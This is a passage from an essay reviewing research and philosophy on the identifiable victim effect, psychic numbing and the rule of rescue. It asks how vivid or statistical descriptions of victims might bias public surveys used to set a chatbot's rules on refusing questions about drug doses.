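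It does give a reason to be wary of the older literature. Of the papers whose statistics the team could check automatically, 46% contained at least one error. In 13%, an error changed whether a result counted as significant, and Lake reports that 70% of these errors favoured the study's hypothesis. These figures are not specific to the early work on identified victims. But that work rests on small samples and on differences that often only just reached significance, so a small error or a flexible choice in the analysis could have greatly affected the results.

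### How defenders explain the failures

One reply is that people respond differently when their money is at stake. Participants in the study by Majumder and colleagues only imagined having $5, and those in the studies by Hart and colleagues promised part of a prize they were unlikely to win. In Lee and Feeley's data, the average effect was reliable for actual gifts (r = .08) but not for intentions. But the fundraising letters and the registered report involved real money and found no significant effect. Kogut and Ritov's first two studies also used hypothetical gifts, so dismissing replications for being hypothetical would mean discounting some of the original evidence as well.

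Online participants may also be distracted, as Hart and colleagues acknowledge, citing evidence that distraction reduces sympathy. But distraction explains their results poorly, because the same participants responded differently to American and Kenyan mothers. Majumder and colleagues' participants also paid enough attention to offer less for Russian children. Someone too distracted to react to a name and a photograph would probably have missed the nationality as well.

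Changes to the materials are harder to dismiss. Majumder and colleagues let people offer at most $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov had set no limit. The average offer was about $3, but about 36% of people offered the full amount for the identified American children, so the limit may have hidden some differences among people willing to give more. Majumder and colleagues also slightly distorted the original photographs to make the children harder to recognise. They reply that an effect which depends on particular pictures would have little general importance. This is a fair reply for psychology, but such an effect could still influence a company's own study if it used the right kind of pictures.

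Defenders can also say that they never expected the effect everywhere. Kogut and Ritov predicted it for single victims who arouse distress, and the mothers described by Hart and colleagues were poor but not about to die. But this does not explain the other null results. Majumder and colleagues described a single sick child, with a name, an age and a photograph, who would die without an expensive drug, and still found no effect.

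The replications are also too small to establish whether the true average effect is zero or about d = 0.10, the average Lee and Feeley found. Vu and colleagues calculated that each of their experiments could reliably detect only a d of 0.28 or more, and Hart and colleagues also accept that they could have missed an effect as small as 0.10. Together, the new studies do make an effect of the size first reported very unlikely, at least for typical appeals and online participants.

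Null results for donations may not carry over to other kinds of response. Erlandsson, Dickert and colleagues (2023), in *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making*, reviewed eight attributes that lead people to value some lives over others, including youth, innocence and being identified. They argue that the size and even the direction of such effects depend on whether people rate one option, rate two side by side or have to choose between them. In one experiment they describe, over 90% of participants treated male and female patients as equally valuable when they could set the numbers themselves, but over 80% of them then chose to help 100 women rather than 100 men when they had to pick one project.

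That experiment was about sex, not identification, but it shows that an attribute can decide people's choices even when it hardly affects their valuations. Many cases about AI systems also end in a choice, such as whether a chatbot should answer or refuse. A detail might decide the answer for a respondent who is torn between the two, even if it would not change how much they would give to charity.

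### When naming a victim lowers the response

The largest dataset on the effect comes from *MyGoodness*, an online game from the MIT Media Lab. Players make ten choices, each between two uses of a sum of money. In one example, a player has $100 and can either receive $98 or pay for meals for ten boys in eastern Europe. The game varies many features at once, including how many people benefit, how old they are and whether they are identified, so researchers can see how the effect of one feature depends on the others.

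*Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide* covers more than 2.7 million decisions by 257,000 people in 203 countries. On average, helping at least three strangers outweighed the strongest effects of giving to oneself, and helping at least six outweighed the strongest effects of giving to a relative. The effect of identifying a victim varied substantially with other details of the scenario and often reversed.

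The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier analysis in which naming a victim made people more charitable on average but less charitable in 26% of conditions, mainly when the recipients were older. Chance would produce some reversals in so many comparisons, but it would not concentrate them among older recipients, so at least part of the pattern is probably real.

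In *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, a signed review of the preprint, Bekkers (2026) questions whom the players represent. Many came from the Moral Machine, an earlier online experiment about whose lives self-driving cars should spare. Having just worked through its dilemmas, they may have approached the next set as a moral test. Half of those who filled in the survey were under 24. People could also play several times, and the data do not identify repeat players.

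Bekkers also objects that the decisions were mostly hypothetical. Only 18,820 of them, under 1%, came from the first three weeks, when players' choices had a chance of being carried out with real money. Some scenarios also asked players to choose between helping one individual directly and helping more people through a named charity, so a player who picked the individual may have distrusted the charity. The researchers had listed the identifiable victim effect as a secondary hypothesis before collecting the data and gave it more prominence afterwards. Because they measured neither feelings nor attention, they can't say why a name helped some recipients and hurt others.

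These criticisms weaken the claims about generosity more than the finding of reversals. A young, self-selected group playing with imaginary money may well look more altruistic than people in general, but it is less clear why that would make them give more to a child who is named and less to an older person who is named. Mixing individuals with charities is a more serious problem for the finding, because a preference about charities could look like a reaction to identification, and that preference might vary between scenarios.

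Other studies have found reversals. Americans offered less when a child was named as Russian, and Lee and Feeley cite work by Tehila Kogut in which identifying people who were responsible for their own plight reduced help. A name may make people think about who the victim is, rather than add a fixed amount of sympathy, and this can reduce help for a victim who is old, foreign or thought to be at fault.

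### Whether an average near zero is reassuring

The average effect could be near zero either because naming a victim hardly ever changes anything or because it raises concern for some victims and lowers it for others. If the first explanation were right, a company could describe its cases as vividly as it liked. Lee and Feeley's data suggest the second, since sampling error would leave about 62% of the variation between results unexplained. Their published figures imply, very roughly, that the true effects had a standard deviation of about .1 around the average of .05. If so, identifying victims would reduce help in about three settings out of ten. Some of that variation comes from conditions that researchers chose because they expected the effect to weaken or reverse, so ordinary cases may vary less.

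Suppose that naming a seven-year-old makes respondents five percentage points more likely to want the chatbot to refuse questions about drug doses, and that naming an eighty-year-old makes them five points less likely to. Across an even mix of the two cases, the average effect of naming is zero, so a company that wrote one rule from that mix might not be misled. A company that wrote separate rules for children's and older people's medicines would make the children's rule stricter, and the older people's rule laxer, than respondents' verdicts on unnamed patients would support, and the average would not reveal either problem.

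Even a small effect could change a close verdict if it always worked in the same direction. If 48% of respondents would want the chatbot to refuse in the plain case, a shift of d = 0.10 in their underlying attitudes would raise that to about 52%. The same shift would make almost no practical difference if 80% already agreed. Whether the effect is too small to matter therefore depends partly on how a company uses the verdicts, because a shift too small to notice in an average rating can change the outcome when the company follows the majority.

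Those who think the effect can be ignored might answer that the variation has little to do with identification. People can learn a victim's age, sex or nationality from a photograph or name, and these details might affect a verdict just as much if the case writer stated them without naming anyone. That is plausible, and it would change which details a company should worry about. Respondents may well want a child's age to count when they judge advice about drug doses, since the same dose can be more dangerous for a child. Few would say on reflection that a patient's nationality should count, yet a case writer may unintentionally reveal it by choosing a name to make the patient seem real.

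## The view that identified people have a stronger moral claim

The experiments measure whether people give an identified victim extra weight. Some philosophers argue that people should.

Suppose a hospital can afford one of two programmes. The first would save Ann, who will otherwise certainly die. The second would remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death from each of 1,000 other people. Each programme saves one life on average, so someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer either. If the second group grows to 2,000 people, helping them saves two lives on average, and someone who counts only expected deaths must choose the group. Those who think identified people have a stronger claim would save Ann when the group is 1,000, and some would still save her when it is 2,000.

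The philosopher Norman Daniels at first thought this preference could have no moral force. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), he says that arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about it, which leaves the problem of how public policy should treat the disagreement. He later edited a collection on the subject with I. Glenn Cohen and Nir Eyal. Their definition of the preference, which Stefánsson quotes in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, concerns people we have identified as being at high risk of great harm. Ann fits this definition because we know that she in particular is in danger.

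### The rule of rescue

The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the imperative people feel to save an identifiable person from death, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) quotes Jonsen's comparison of transplant teams and artificial hearts with the ropes people throw to the drowning. Jonsen thought the imperative had great moral significance but feared it had grown into "a compulsion, more instinctive than rational". Each year, artificial hearts might give 25,000 people four more years of life, at the expense of "invisible multitudes" who would die of other conditions.

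Health systems find the rule of rescue hard to resist. When officials in Oregon ranked medical services by cost-effectiveness, they had to reorder the list substantially because they and the public wanted life-saving treatments such as appendectomies to come before more cost-effective ones such as tooth capping. NICE, which assesses treatments for England's National Health Service, says it cannot apply the rule. It normally accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health. For some very rare diseases, however, it accepts £100,000, or up to £300,000 if the benefit is large enough. Charlton estimates that each year gained at those prices deprives other patients of between 6 and 60 years, and concludes that NICE acts in accordance with the rule, though probably not because of it.

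A widespread practice can still be unjustified. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, points out that people sympathize more easily with a good-looking mother of two than with an unemployed single patient who has few friends, though both may need treatment equally. A justification for saving Ann therefore has to rest on something other than sympathy for her.

### The strength of each person's complaint

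One proposed justification comes from the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an action is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test this, contractualists compare individuals' complaints against each principle one at a time, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. This explains why we should save one person's life instead of curing any number of headaches, since nobody with a headache suffers anything as bad as death.

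Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, extends this reasoning to risks by comparing what each person stands to lose, as judged before anyone knows how the risks will turn out. If a complaint is proportional to the chance of harm, Ann's complaint against being left to die is 1,000 times as strong as that of anyone in the other group. Enlarging the group doesn't make any individual's complaint stronger, so this reasoning favours Ann against 2,000 people as well as against 1,000.

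Daniels reaches a more limited conclusion from fairness. Żuradzki's *The Preference Toward Identified Victims and Rescue Duties* illustrates the argument with five people. One of them, A, will die without help, and so will one of the other four, but nobody knows which. We can save either A or the unknown victim. Daniels holds that we have a stronger obligation to A, who faces certain death while each of the others faces a 25% risk. On this view, a chance of living is a good that we are distributing, and A has the least of it. But Daniels thinks this consideration can only break ties. It would favour Ann over the 1,000, but even one extra person in the group would outweigh it.

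### Judging complaints after the risks resolve

Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 will die without the second programme, and that this person will be Bob. If the hospital saves Ann, Bob dies, so after the event he has as serious a complaint as Ann would have had. The hospital cannot know in advance that the victim will be Bob, but Verweij argues that it does not need to. Contractualists consider the reasons that anyone in a given position would have, and they already know that somebody will be in Bob's position.

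If complaints count in this way, Ann and Bob have equal claims. In the larger group, two people have complaints as serious as Ann's. Contractualists can decide between equally serious complaints by counting them, so they should choose the group. Verweij concludes that contractualism supports rescuing Ann only if we ignore how things look after the risks resolve. Assuming that we should ignore this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether future victims count as much as present ones.

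Those who judge complaints before the event have an independent argument for doing so. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a vaccine that would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and give each a one-in-a-million risk of death. The vaccine improves every child's prospects, so it seems right to use it. Yet about 100 children will die, and each will have lost more than any child would have lost to the disease. If we compare complaints only after the event, we apparently have to withhold the vaccine. Similar reasoning would seem to rule out air travel, since planes occasionally kill people on the ground.

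Verweij points out that contractualists cannot call such caution excessive on the grounds that it burdens millions of people to prevent a few deaths, because that argument adds small burdens together. They can say that a passenger who has gained from flying all his life has no reasonable complaint about its risks, but this does not answer the complaint of someone too poor to fly who dies when a plane crashes into her home.

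Judging complaints beforehand also has a problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this approach cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive compensation. If a child who dies from the vaccine never had a complaint about more than a one-in-a-million risk, it is hard to see why we owe that child's parents more than we owe any other parents. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, therefore proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they face.

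Verweij also objects that the timing of a decision would determine who lives. Suppose the hospital sets its annual budget on 1 January. Ann is already ill, so she has a strong complaint and the hospital pays for her treatment. A patient who develops the same disease on 2 January had only a small risk of it when the hospital decided, and so is not treated. The hospital would find it hard to justify that difference to the second patient.

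### How many people Ann's claim can outweigh

If nothing limits it, Frick's reasoning implies that we should save one identified person rather than hundreds of unidentified ones. Francis imagines that we can save either Ted, a Californian, or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, so nobody in New York has a complaint nearly as strong as Ted's. But it is very hard to believe that we should let 800 people die to save one.

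Frick agrees that we should not, and treats the comparison of complaints as only one part of morality. Fairness favours Ted, but our reasons to promote people's wellbeing favour the New Yorkers. Stefánsson objects that Frick gives no principled way to weigh the two kinds of reason. Francis adds that if an account of wellbeing gives the right answers in such cases, we do not need fairness at all. I think Frick could reasonably reply that this goes too far, because fairness could still decide between Ann and the 1,000, where the expected numbers of deaths are equal.

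Stefánsson tries to set a limit with a single principle. An extra chance of survival may have less moral value when it goes to someone who is already likely to survive, just as an extra pair of shoes is worth less to someone who already has three pairs. Suppose the moral value of a person's chance of survival is the square root of that chance. Saving Ann raises her chance from 0 to 1 and adds a value of 1. Removing the risk from someone else raises that person's chance from 0.999 to 1 and adds about 0.0005. Doing this for 1,000 people adds about 0.5, and doing it for 2,000 adds just over 1, so Ann has priority until the group reaches almost 2,000. With a cube root, she would keep it until the group reached about 3,000.

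The principle also gives Ann less priority when everyone's life is precarious. Suppose the others have only a 50% chance of survival and the programme would raise it to 50.1%. On the square-root formula, about 1,415 of them would outweigh Ann's claim. Stefánsson regards this as an advantage, because it gives a poor country with high death rates less reason to spend heavily on a few identified patients.

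It is more plausible that a limit exists than that it lies at any particular point, since its location depends on how steeply the value of extra chances falls. Stefánsson also allows that extra chances may become more valuable again when a person is very close to certain survival. People with a 99.9% chance may be close enough, which would strengthen the group's case against Ann.

### Equal worth and missing information

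Stefánsson discusses a chapter in the 2015 collection by the bioethicist Dan Brock, who starts from the principle that all human lives have equal moral worth. Other things being equal, it is better to save more lives, and anyone who favours identified people must explain why without valuing their lives more. Michael Slote's defence, which appeals to the empathy we feel for definite, present people, seems to fail this test, because some people arouse no empathy in anyone. Stefánsson's own account, which gives priority to whoever has the lowest chance of survival, does better. On this account, Bob would have had priority if he had been the one facing certain death.

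Some philosophers, including Michael Otsuka, object that views of this general kind can recommend a choice we know we would reject if we had more information. Suppose exactly two of the 2,000 will die. If the hospital knew they were Bob and Carol, it would have to choose between two certain deaths and one, and it would save the two. The hospital already knows it would make the same choice whichever two names it learned, so it is hard to see why it should save Ann just because it has not learned them.

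The objection has less force if the risks are independent. There is then about a 14% chance that none of the 2,000 will die and a 27% chance that exactly one will, so the hospital does not know that full information would favour the group. It would have to rely on the expected number of deaths, which, according to Francis, is what Otsuka thinks matters in related cases. Francis would also let the group's claims count, because each person risks death, not a headache. Together, 2,000 claims each a thousandth as strong as Ann's would be twice as strong as hers.

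Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, answers the problem of missing information by separating two kinds of risk. Suppose Bob and Carol already have an undetected heart defect that is certain to kill them. The 1 in 1,000 figure then reflects only the hospital's ignorance, and Steuwer's view would give each of them as strong a complaint as Ann's. But if the deaths depend on a chance event that has not happened yet, all 2,000 people really face a small risk, and Ann's complaint is stronger than any of theirs.

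Steuwer's view makes a great deal depend on whether it is already settled who will be harmed. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a flu vaccine that will kill ten people who have an unknown sensitivity to it with one that will kill ten people at random. They find it difficult to defend treating the two differently, but Steuwer's view seems to require it.

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, considers cases that have no definite victim, even in hindsight. If we distribute a vaccine, there may be no fact about which of the vaccinated people would otherwise have died. Hare asks whether people who do not give to charity can take consolation in the thought that no particular person is worse off as a result. If they could, we would be excused from preventing any number of deaths whenever the danger was unpredictable enough. The absence of a definite victim is therefore an unattractive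 reason for favouring Ann.

Hare is not wholly opposed to favouring identified people. Żuradzki reports an argument from Hare's paper that it is better to benefit one person a lot than many people a little. Saving Ann gives her a great benefit, while removing the risk gives each member of the group a small one. Żuradzki objects that this compares Ann's actual outcome with everyone else's prospects. Stefánsson suggests that Hare's argument, like Daniels's, may not justify saving Ann when the alternative would save more lives. On that reading, Hare would agree with the critics once the group reaches 2,000.

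### Four possible causes and their justification

Whether the ordinary preference for identified victims is defensible depends partly on what causes it. Jenni and Loewenstein considered four differences between identified and statistical victims: how vividly we see them, how certain their deaths are, what share of the endangered group we can save, and whether we act before or after the event that endangers them.

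Jenni and Loewenstein thought vividness was the hardest reason to defend, because a policy of favouring familiar victims would let media coverage decide who gets help. The case for certainty was less clear. Most people would rather take a 50:50 chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for certain, and they may also find certain deaths worse than uncertain ones, but it is unclear whether they would endorse this as a principle for saving lives. Concern about the share of a group at risk might reflect a fair wish to avoid concentrating danger on a few people, although the choice of group is often arbitrary. Jenni and Loewenstein made a possible exception for groups defined by where people live or by a sensitive demographic characteristic. Acting after the event raises questions of responsibility and blame, but they doubted that the emotions involved should decide policy.

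In their first study, with 127 people, vividness made no significant difference even when respondents compared the two accident victims side by side. The study also did not support timing as a cause. In the scenarios about timing, a person either had been exposed to a deadly pesticide or was about to be. Among those who rated the scenarios separately, 24 gave prevention more importance and 12 gave treatment more. This may be because leaving the field unsprayed would cost nothing and would protect the person not yet exposed.

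The second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, began with a case that combined all four differences. Participants imagined running a hospital. In one version they refused to pay for an experimental treatment for a child with acute lead poisoning, and in the other they refused to pay for lead tests for every child in the area. The treatment had a 0.1% chance of saving the child, and there was a 0.1% chance that any local child would be exposed to fatal levels of lead. In both versions a child died. Participants felt more responsible for the child in hospital, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. That difference is hard to defend as a moral judgement, because the treatment would almost certainly have failed, whereas the tests might well have found the other child in time.

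Participants also gave a road project more priority when the two pedestrians it would save each year were described as 2 of 4 deaths at an intersection than when they were described as 2 of 1,700 deaths across Pennsylvania. The difference was about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale and fell just short of significance. The amount of uncertainty and the timing of the rescue made no significant difference. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share saved might explain the whole identifiable victim effect.

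This finding gives less support to Ann's claim than it appears to. The 1,700 were people who had died in road accidents, not everyone who used the roads, and the 50,000 in the first study were also annual deaths. Everyone in both the larger and smaller groups would die without help, so no individual had a stronger complaint. Participants preferred to eliminate a larger share of the deaths, a preference that neither Frick nor Daniels defends.

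The first study's test of certainty also differs from the choice about Ann. Each of 1,000 people who had bought a yogurt faced a 1% risk as far as anyone could tell, whether ten deaths were certain or only expected. Neither comparison set one person facing certain death against many people facing small risks, so the experiments do not show whether people would stand by a decision to save Ann.

### Concentrated risk and mere description

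None of the complaint-based arguments depends on Ann's name. Francis shows this with a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Francis stipulates that we know all of these people by name. The names do not make the New Yorkers' risks larger, and Frick's reasoning would still favour the Texans. It would also favour Ann if the hospital knew her only as a patient who will die without treatment.

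A concentrated or certain risk may therefore be a moral reason to help someone, but a name or photograph is hard to defend as one. The two are easy to confuse because we often learn both at once. If a test shows that Bob will die, his known risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to certainty. Frick would treat his complaint as much stronger for that reason, but a photograph of Bob would not strengthen it further.

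*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* rejects identifiability as a moral reason. It cites John McKie and Jeff Richardson, who ask why people lucky or manipulative enough to attract media attention should have a special claim on resources. Political campaigns have the same problem, since people who cannot be named are no less real than those who can. Jenni and Loewenstein note that during the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, opponents could name workers who would lose their jobs, but supporters could give only the number of jobs the agreement would create.

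Verweij gives one argument that it matters who the victim is. In 2010, rescuers spent 69 days and between $10 million and $20 million saving 33 men from a collapsed mine at Copiapó in Chile. Spending the money on mine safety might have saved more lives. But a community that abandoned its trapped miners would be refusing solidarity to its own members and their families, and Verweij thinks solidarity has value beyond the lives it saves.

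The argument works best for people whom a community already regards as its own, but outsiders and unpopular people may need help just as much. Verweij therefore concludes that solidarity should not determine which patients receive scarce treatment, although it can support a health system that guarantees basic care to all.

### What removing identification would lose

Someone surveying the public about such choices might try to prevent bias by describing every victim statistically. The danger to Ann and the danger to the 1,000 would each become "one expected death", so respondents would see no difference between the programmes. If the group had 2,000 people, respondents would see a choice between preventing one expected death and preventing two, and would presumably choose two.

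If Ann has a stronger claim, the survey would have removed the fact that gives her one. Even respondents who firmly believe that we should help the person in the greatest danger could not express that belief, and they would appear to care only about expected deaths. If Daniels is right that reasonable people disagree about this, the wording would have settled a question that should have been put to respondents.

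The survey can avoid this without naming or picturing anyone by saying that one patient will certainly die without treatment and that each of 2,000 others faces a 1-in-1,000 risk. It should also say whether a fixed number of the 2,000 will die and whether their fate is already settled, because the objections from Otsuka and Steuwer depend on those facts. Respondents who value solidarity might still want to know whether Ann belongs to their community, and removing her name would remove that information too.

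## The view that concrete cases correct indifference to large numbers

Describing everyone in danger as a number might also lead respondents to care too little. Suppose someone wants the chatbot to refuse in the case of the named seven-year-old, but to answer when the expected harm is two injuries among a million users. On this view, the second judgment is the mistaken one, because the figure did not make the injuries feel real in the way the named child did. The company should therefore trust the judgment about the vivid case more.

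### Slovic's account of numbing

Slovic asked why people who will do a great deal for one child ignored the mass killings in Rwanda and Darfur. In 2004, the nightly newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS together gave the Darfur genocide 26 minutes. Slovic argues that information means little to people without affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad. Attention and mental images produce this feeling, which moves people to help. A death toll gives them no face to picture, so they can understand the figure without caring much about it.

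If every life counts equally, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. Slovic thinks people's actual valuations depart from this in two ways. In psychophysical numbing, each further life adds less value than the one before, much as a lamp seems to brighten a dark room more than a bright one. A simple formula makes the value proportional to N raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is 0.5, saving 100 lives seems only ten times as valuable as saving one, and the 88th life adds about 5% as much as the first. In compassion fade, the total response shrinks as the number grows.

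An experiment that Slovic describes shows that people can have trouble judging a benefit from a bare number. Students rated their support for new airport safety equipment. Those who read that it would save 98% of 150 people at risk supported it more than those who read that it would save 150 people. Even saving 85% of the 150, or about 128 people, drew more support than saving all of them. Few people would defend that ordering on reflection, so the students' ratings of the plain number were a poor guide to what they valued. But a percentage was enough to make the benefit feel large in this experiment, without a vivid victim.

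### Saving the same number from a larger disaster

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are in danger (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1996). In one study, 162 students at the University of Oregon considered sending a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any camp, but some camps held 11,000 refugees and others 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.5 on average for the small camps and 4.5 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

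Camp size mattered to the students just as much when other countries already met most of a camp's need for clean water as when the camp had almost none. This suggests they did not prefer smaller camps for the sensible reason that scarce water could start a riot in a crowded camp, or that disease could spread faster there. If they had, the plane should have seemed least useful in large camps with almost no clean water.

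In another study, 165 students stated how many lives a medical treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. About 65% required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both replications of the plane study found numbing again, about as strong as the original in one and much weaker in the other. In the original refugee study, 54 students compared aid that would save 4,500 refugees with unrelated programmes for transport and employment. They favoured the aid more when it went to a small camp, but people in all three replications favoured it more when it went to a large one. The way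 researchers put the question can therefore reverse people's numbing to large disasters.

### Fading from the second victim

Västfjäll and colleagues looked for compassion fade in much smaller groups. They showed Swedish students photographs of children in need, such as Rokia and a boy called Moussa, and asked how much they would give to one child or to several together. The table shows the average gifts in Swedish kronor:

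| Study | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined gifts (208 people) | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Real gifts (168 people) | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real gifts, with muscle recordings (107 people) | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Imagined gifts, unrelated children (131 people, including the row below) | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Imagined gifts, children described as a family | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

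Donations fell from the second child onward in every study of unrelated children. But the drop was much smaller with real money, and in the study of 168 people it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. The drop disappeared when the children were described as a family, which suggests that donors respond to how easily they can think of the victims as one unit, although that comparison had only about 26 people in each group.

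In the third study, electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile. This activity was highest for a single child, and students who showed more of it also tended to give more. Signs of negative feeling did not predict giving. This is hard to reconcile with Kogut and Ritov's finding that people gave more to a single child because the child's plight distressed them.

*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts et al., 2019) is a broader test, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people. It found that when there were more victims, people said they would help less and did help less. They also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would make less difference. But group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, meaning how much people felt for the victims.

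That last result fits poorly with Slovic's account. If large numbers fail to convey suffering, concern for the victims should fall as the group grows. Donors may instead care about a large group but doubt that a few dollars will achieve much. If so, compassion fade would be less relevant to the chatbot, because respondents who judge its behaviour pay nothing and do not anticipate the pleasure of giving.

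Compassion fade may also be weaker outside experiments. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, analysed more than 60,000 campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe, controlling for category and description. Campaigns that pictured more people raised at least as much money as those picturing fewer, and in some analyses more. However, the number of people pictured only roughly indicates how many will benefit. Visitors to the site also see many campaigns at once, whereas Butts and colleagues excluded studies in which people compared groups of different sizes.

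### Adding a face to the figures

If statistics leave people unmoved because they don't show individuals, adding stories about individuals should make the statistics more moving. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, tested this with three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One told the stories of individuals and families with photographs, one used charts and maps, and one was half stories and half data. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus. Among the 460 people in the analysis, the average gift was $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the data and $0.75 after the mixture. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant.

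The mixed video contained half as many stories, so the lower donations do not prove that the charts numbed anyone. But its stories did not raise donations above the level for data alone. Slovic notes the same result when Small and colleagues combined Rokia's story with statistics. A company that presents a named child alongside the number of people at risk therefore can't assume that respondents will combine sympathy for the child with a sense of scale.

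### Which answer is mistaken

If people respond more strongly to the child than to the number, they are inconsistent, but they could remove the inconsistency by caring less about the child or more about the number. The lesson that Small and colleagues gave donors lowered gifts to Rokia without raising gifts to statistical victims. This result fits both the view that people care too much about the child and the view that they care too little about the number. Donors may have withheld money that they would have given only out of sympathy, or the lesson may have weakened the one response that was strong enough.

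Similar donations to identified and statistical victims would not show that people respond adequately to large numbers either. Donors in Maier and colleagues' replication offered about as much for one child as for millions of people, which the researchers interpret as scope insensitivity. If each life counts equally, the larger crisis is far worse, and giving the same amount to both may be too weak a response to it.

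Donations are a poor test of indifference to large numbers, however, because a few dollars buy about the same amount of food whether three children are hungry or three million. A donor who values every life equally may therefore have no reason to give more to the appeal for three million. Policy judgements are a better test, because a rule for a chatbot applies to all its users and the number of injuries grows with the number of users.

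People seem to endorse the equal worth of lives when researchers ask them directly. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, showed 41 people in Vienna three plans for distributing food aid. As the number of people in need grew, aid rose proportionally under the first plan, rose more and more slowly under the second, and fell under the third. People rated the proportional plan highest, about three quarters chose it, and nobody chose the plan in which aid fell. But when the same people had to pick a project, about two thirds of those who answered preferred feeding 102 of 115 starving people to feeding 105 of 247.

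This result supports Slovic's view if the general principle reflects people's considered judgment. But the choice meant saving only three fewer people, and some participants may have thought that saving nearly a whole group justified that loss. In the study of 54 students, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked directly whether it was better to save 4,500 people in the smaller camp or the larger one. Nearly all the students knew that the number saved would be the same, yet 44% chose the smaller camp and 42% had no preference. So a direct question does not always lead people to count lives equally.

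Some philosophers reject the principle. Dickert and colleagues mention John Taurek, who denied that the value of saving different people can be added together. If we could save either one person or fifty, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. On his view, someone who responds equally to one victim and to fifty has not made a mistake.

### Concern for one person without a sense of scale

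A vivid case can also produce a better verdict without making people more sensitive to numbers. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students to choose between two responses to a chemical leak. Plan A had an even chance of 60 or 40 deaths, and plan B had an even chance of 150 deaths or none. Plan B would cause 25 more deaths on average, but about half the students chose it. In a second version, plan B's better outcome included the death of one engineer, and the students were given his name, John Davis, and shown his photograph. Only 34% chose plan B in this version.

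More students therefore chose the plan with fewer expected deaths. But adding the engineer raised plan B's expected toll only from 75 to 75.5, so students who switched had accepted 25 extra expected deaths but reacted to another half. When three named engineers might die, 40% chose plan B, though this increase could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the name mattered, because no group read about a single unnamed death. Many students had liked plan B because it might cost no lives, and they may have switched because the engineer's death removed that possibility.

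Names and faces might even make people less sensitive to scale. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, asked 168 people in Germany to imagine giving money to one hungry child or to five. When the children were shown without names or photographs, people offered an average of €33 for one child and €51 for five. When names and photographs were included, they offered an average of €64 for one and €35 for five. The offers varied widely and each group had only about 42 people, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

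Slovic warns that feelings favour individual victims and sensational stories close to home, and concludes that "we cannot rely on" these feelings. He puts more hope in deliberation, and in laws and institutions that would compel governments to respond to genocide. His work therefore supports the claim that people underreact to numbers more than it supports the claim that vivid cases correct this.

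In the chatbot example, a vivid case would correct at most one side of the comparison. The families who need to know a safe dose may also be known only as a number, so respondents who are numb to figures will underrate both the harm of a refusal and the injuries from wrong answers. Naming a child injured by a wrong answer while leaving the families as a statistic could make the comparison less fair than using numbers for both.

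Changing how a number is presented may work better. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read the death tolls of wars and judged how serious the wars were. Ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as bad when the tolls covered the whole war, but the response was almost exactly proportional when the same losses were given as deaths per day. This may be because, according to a model in an article from the British Academy, people judge a death toll against others they have come across, and since most deadly events kill few people, they notice differences between small tolls much more than differences between large ones. If that is right, respondents need a familiar comparison more than an identifiable victim.

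### Evidence that would support the view

The best evidence for this view would be respondents who, after reflection, raised the value they gave to statistical victims instead of lowering the value they gave to an identified person. The study of medical treatments offers some signs that this can happen. In it, 28% of the students required a treatment to save the same number of lives whichever disease was involved, and their median answer was only 100. These students therefore valued each life much more highly than those who required thousands. But they were different people, so the result does not show that anyone would move from one answer to the other.

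Dickert and colleagues describe a more direct approach by Christopher Hsee and co-workers, who asked people to value helping one person before asking about many. After answering the first question, people can see that the answer they would usually give to the second is too low, and raise it. They might also multiply their first answer just to look consistent, without thinking the higher figure is right.

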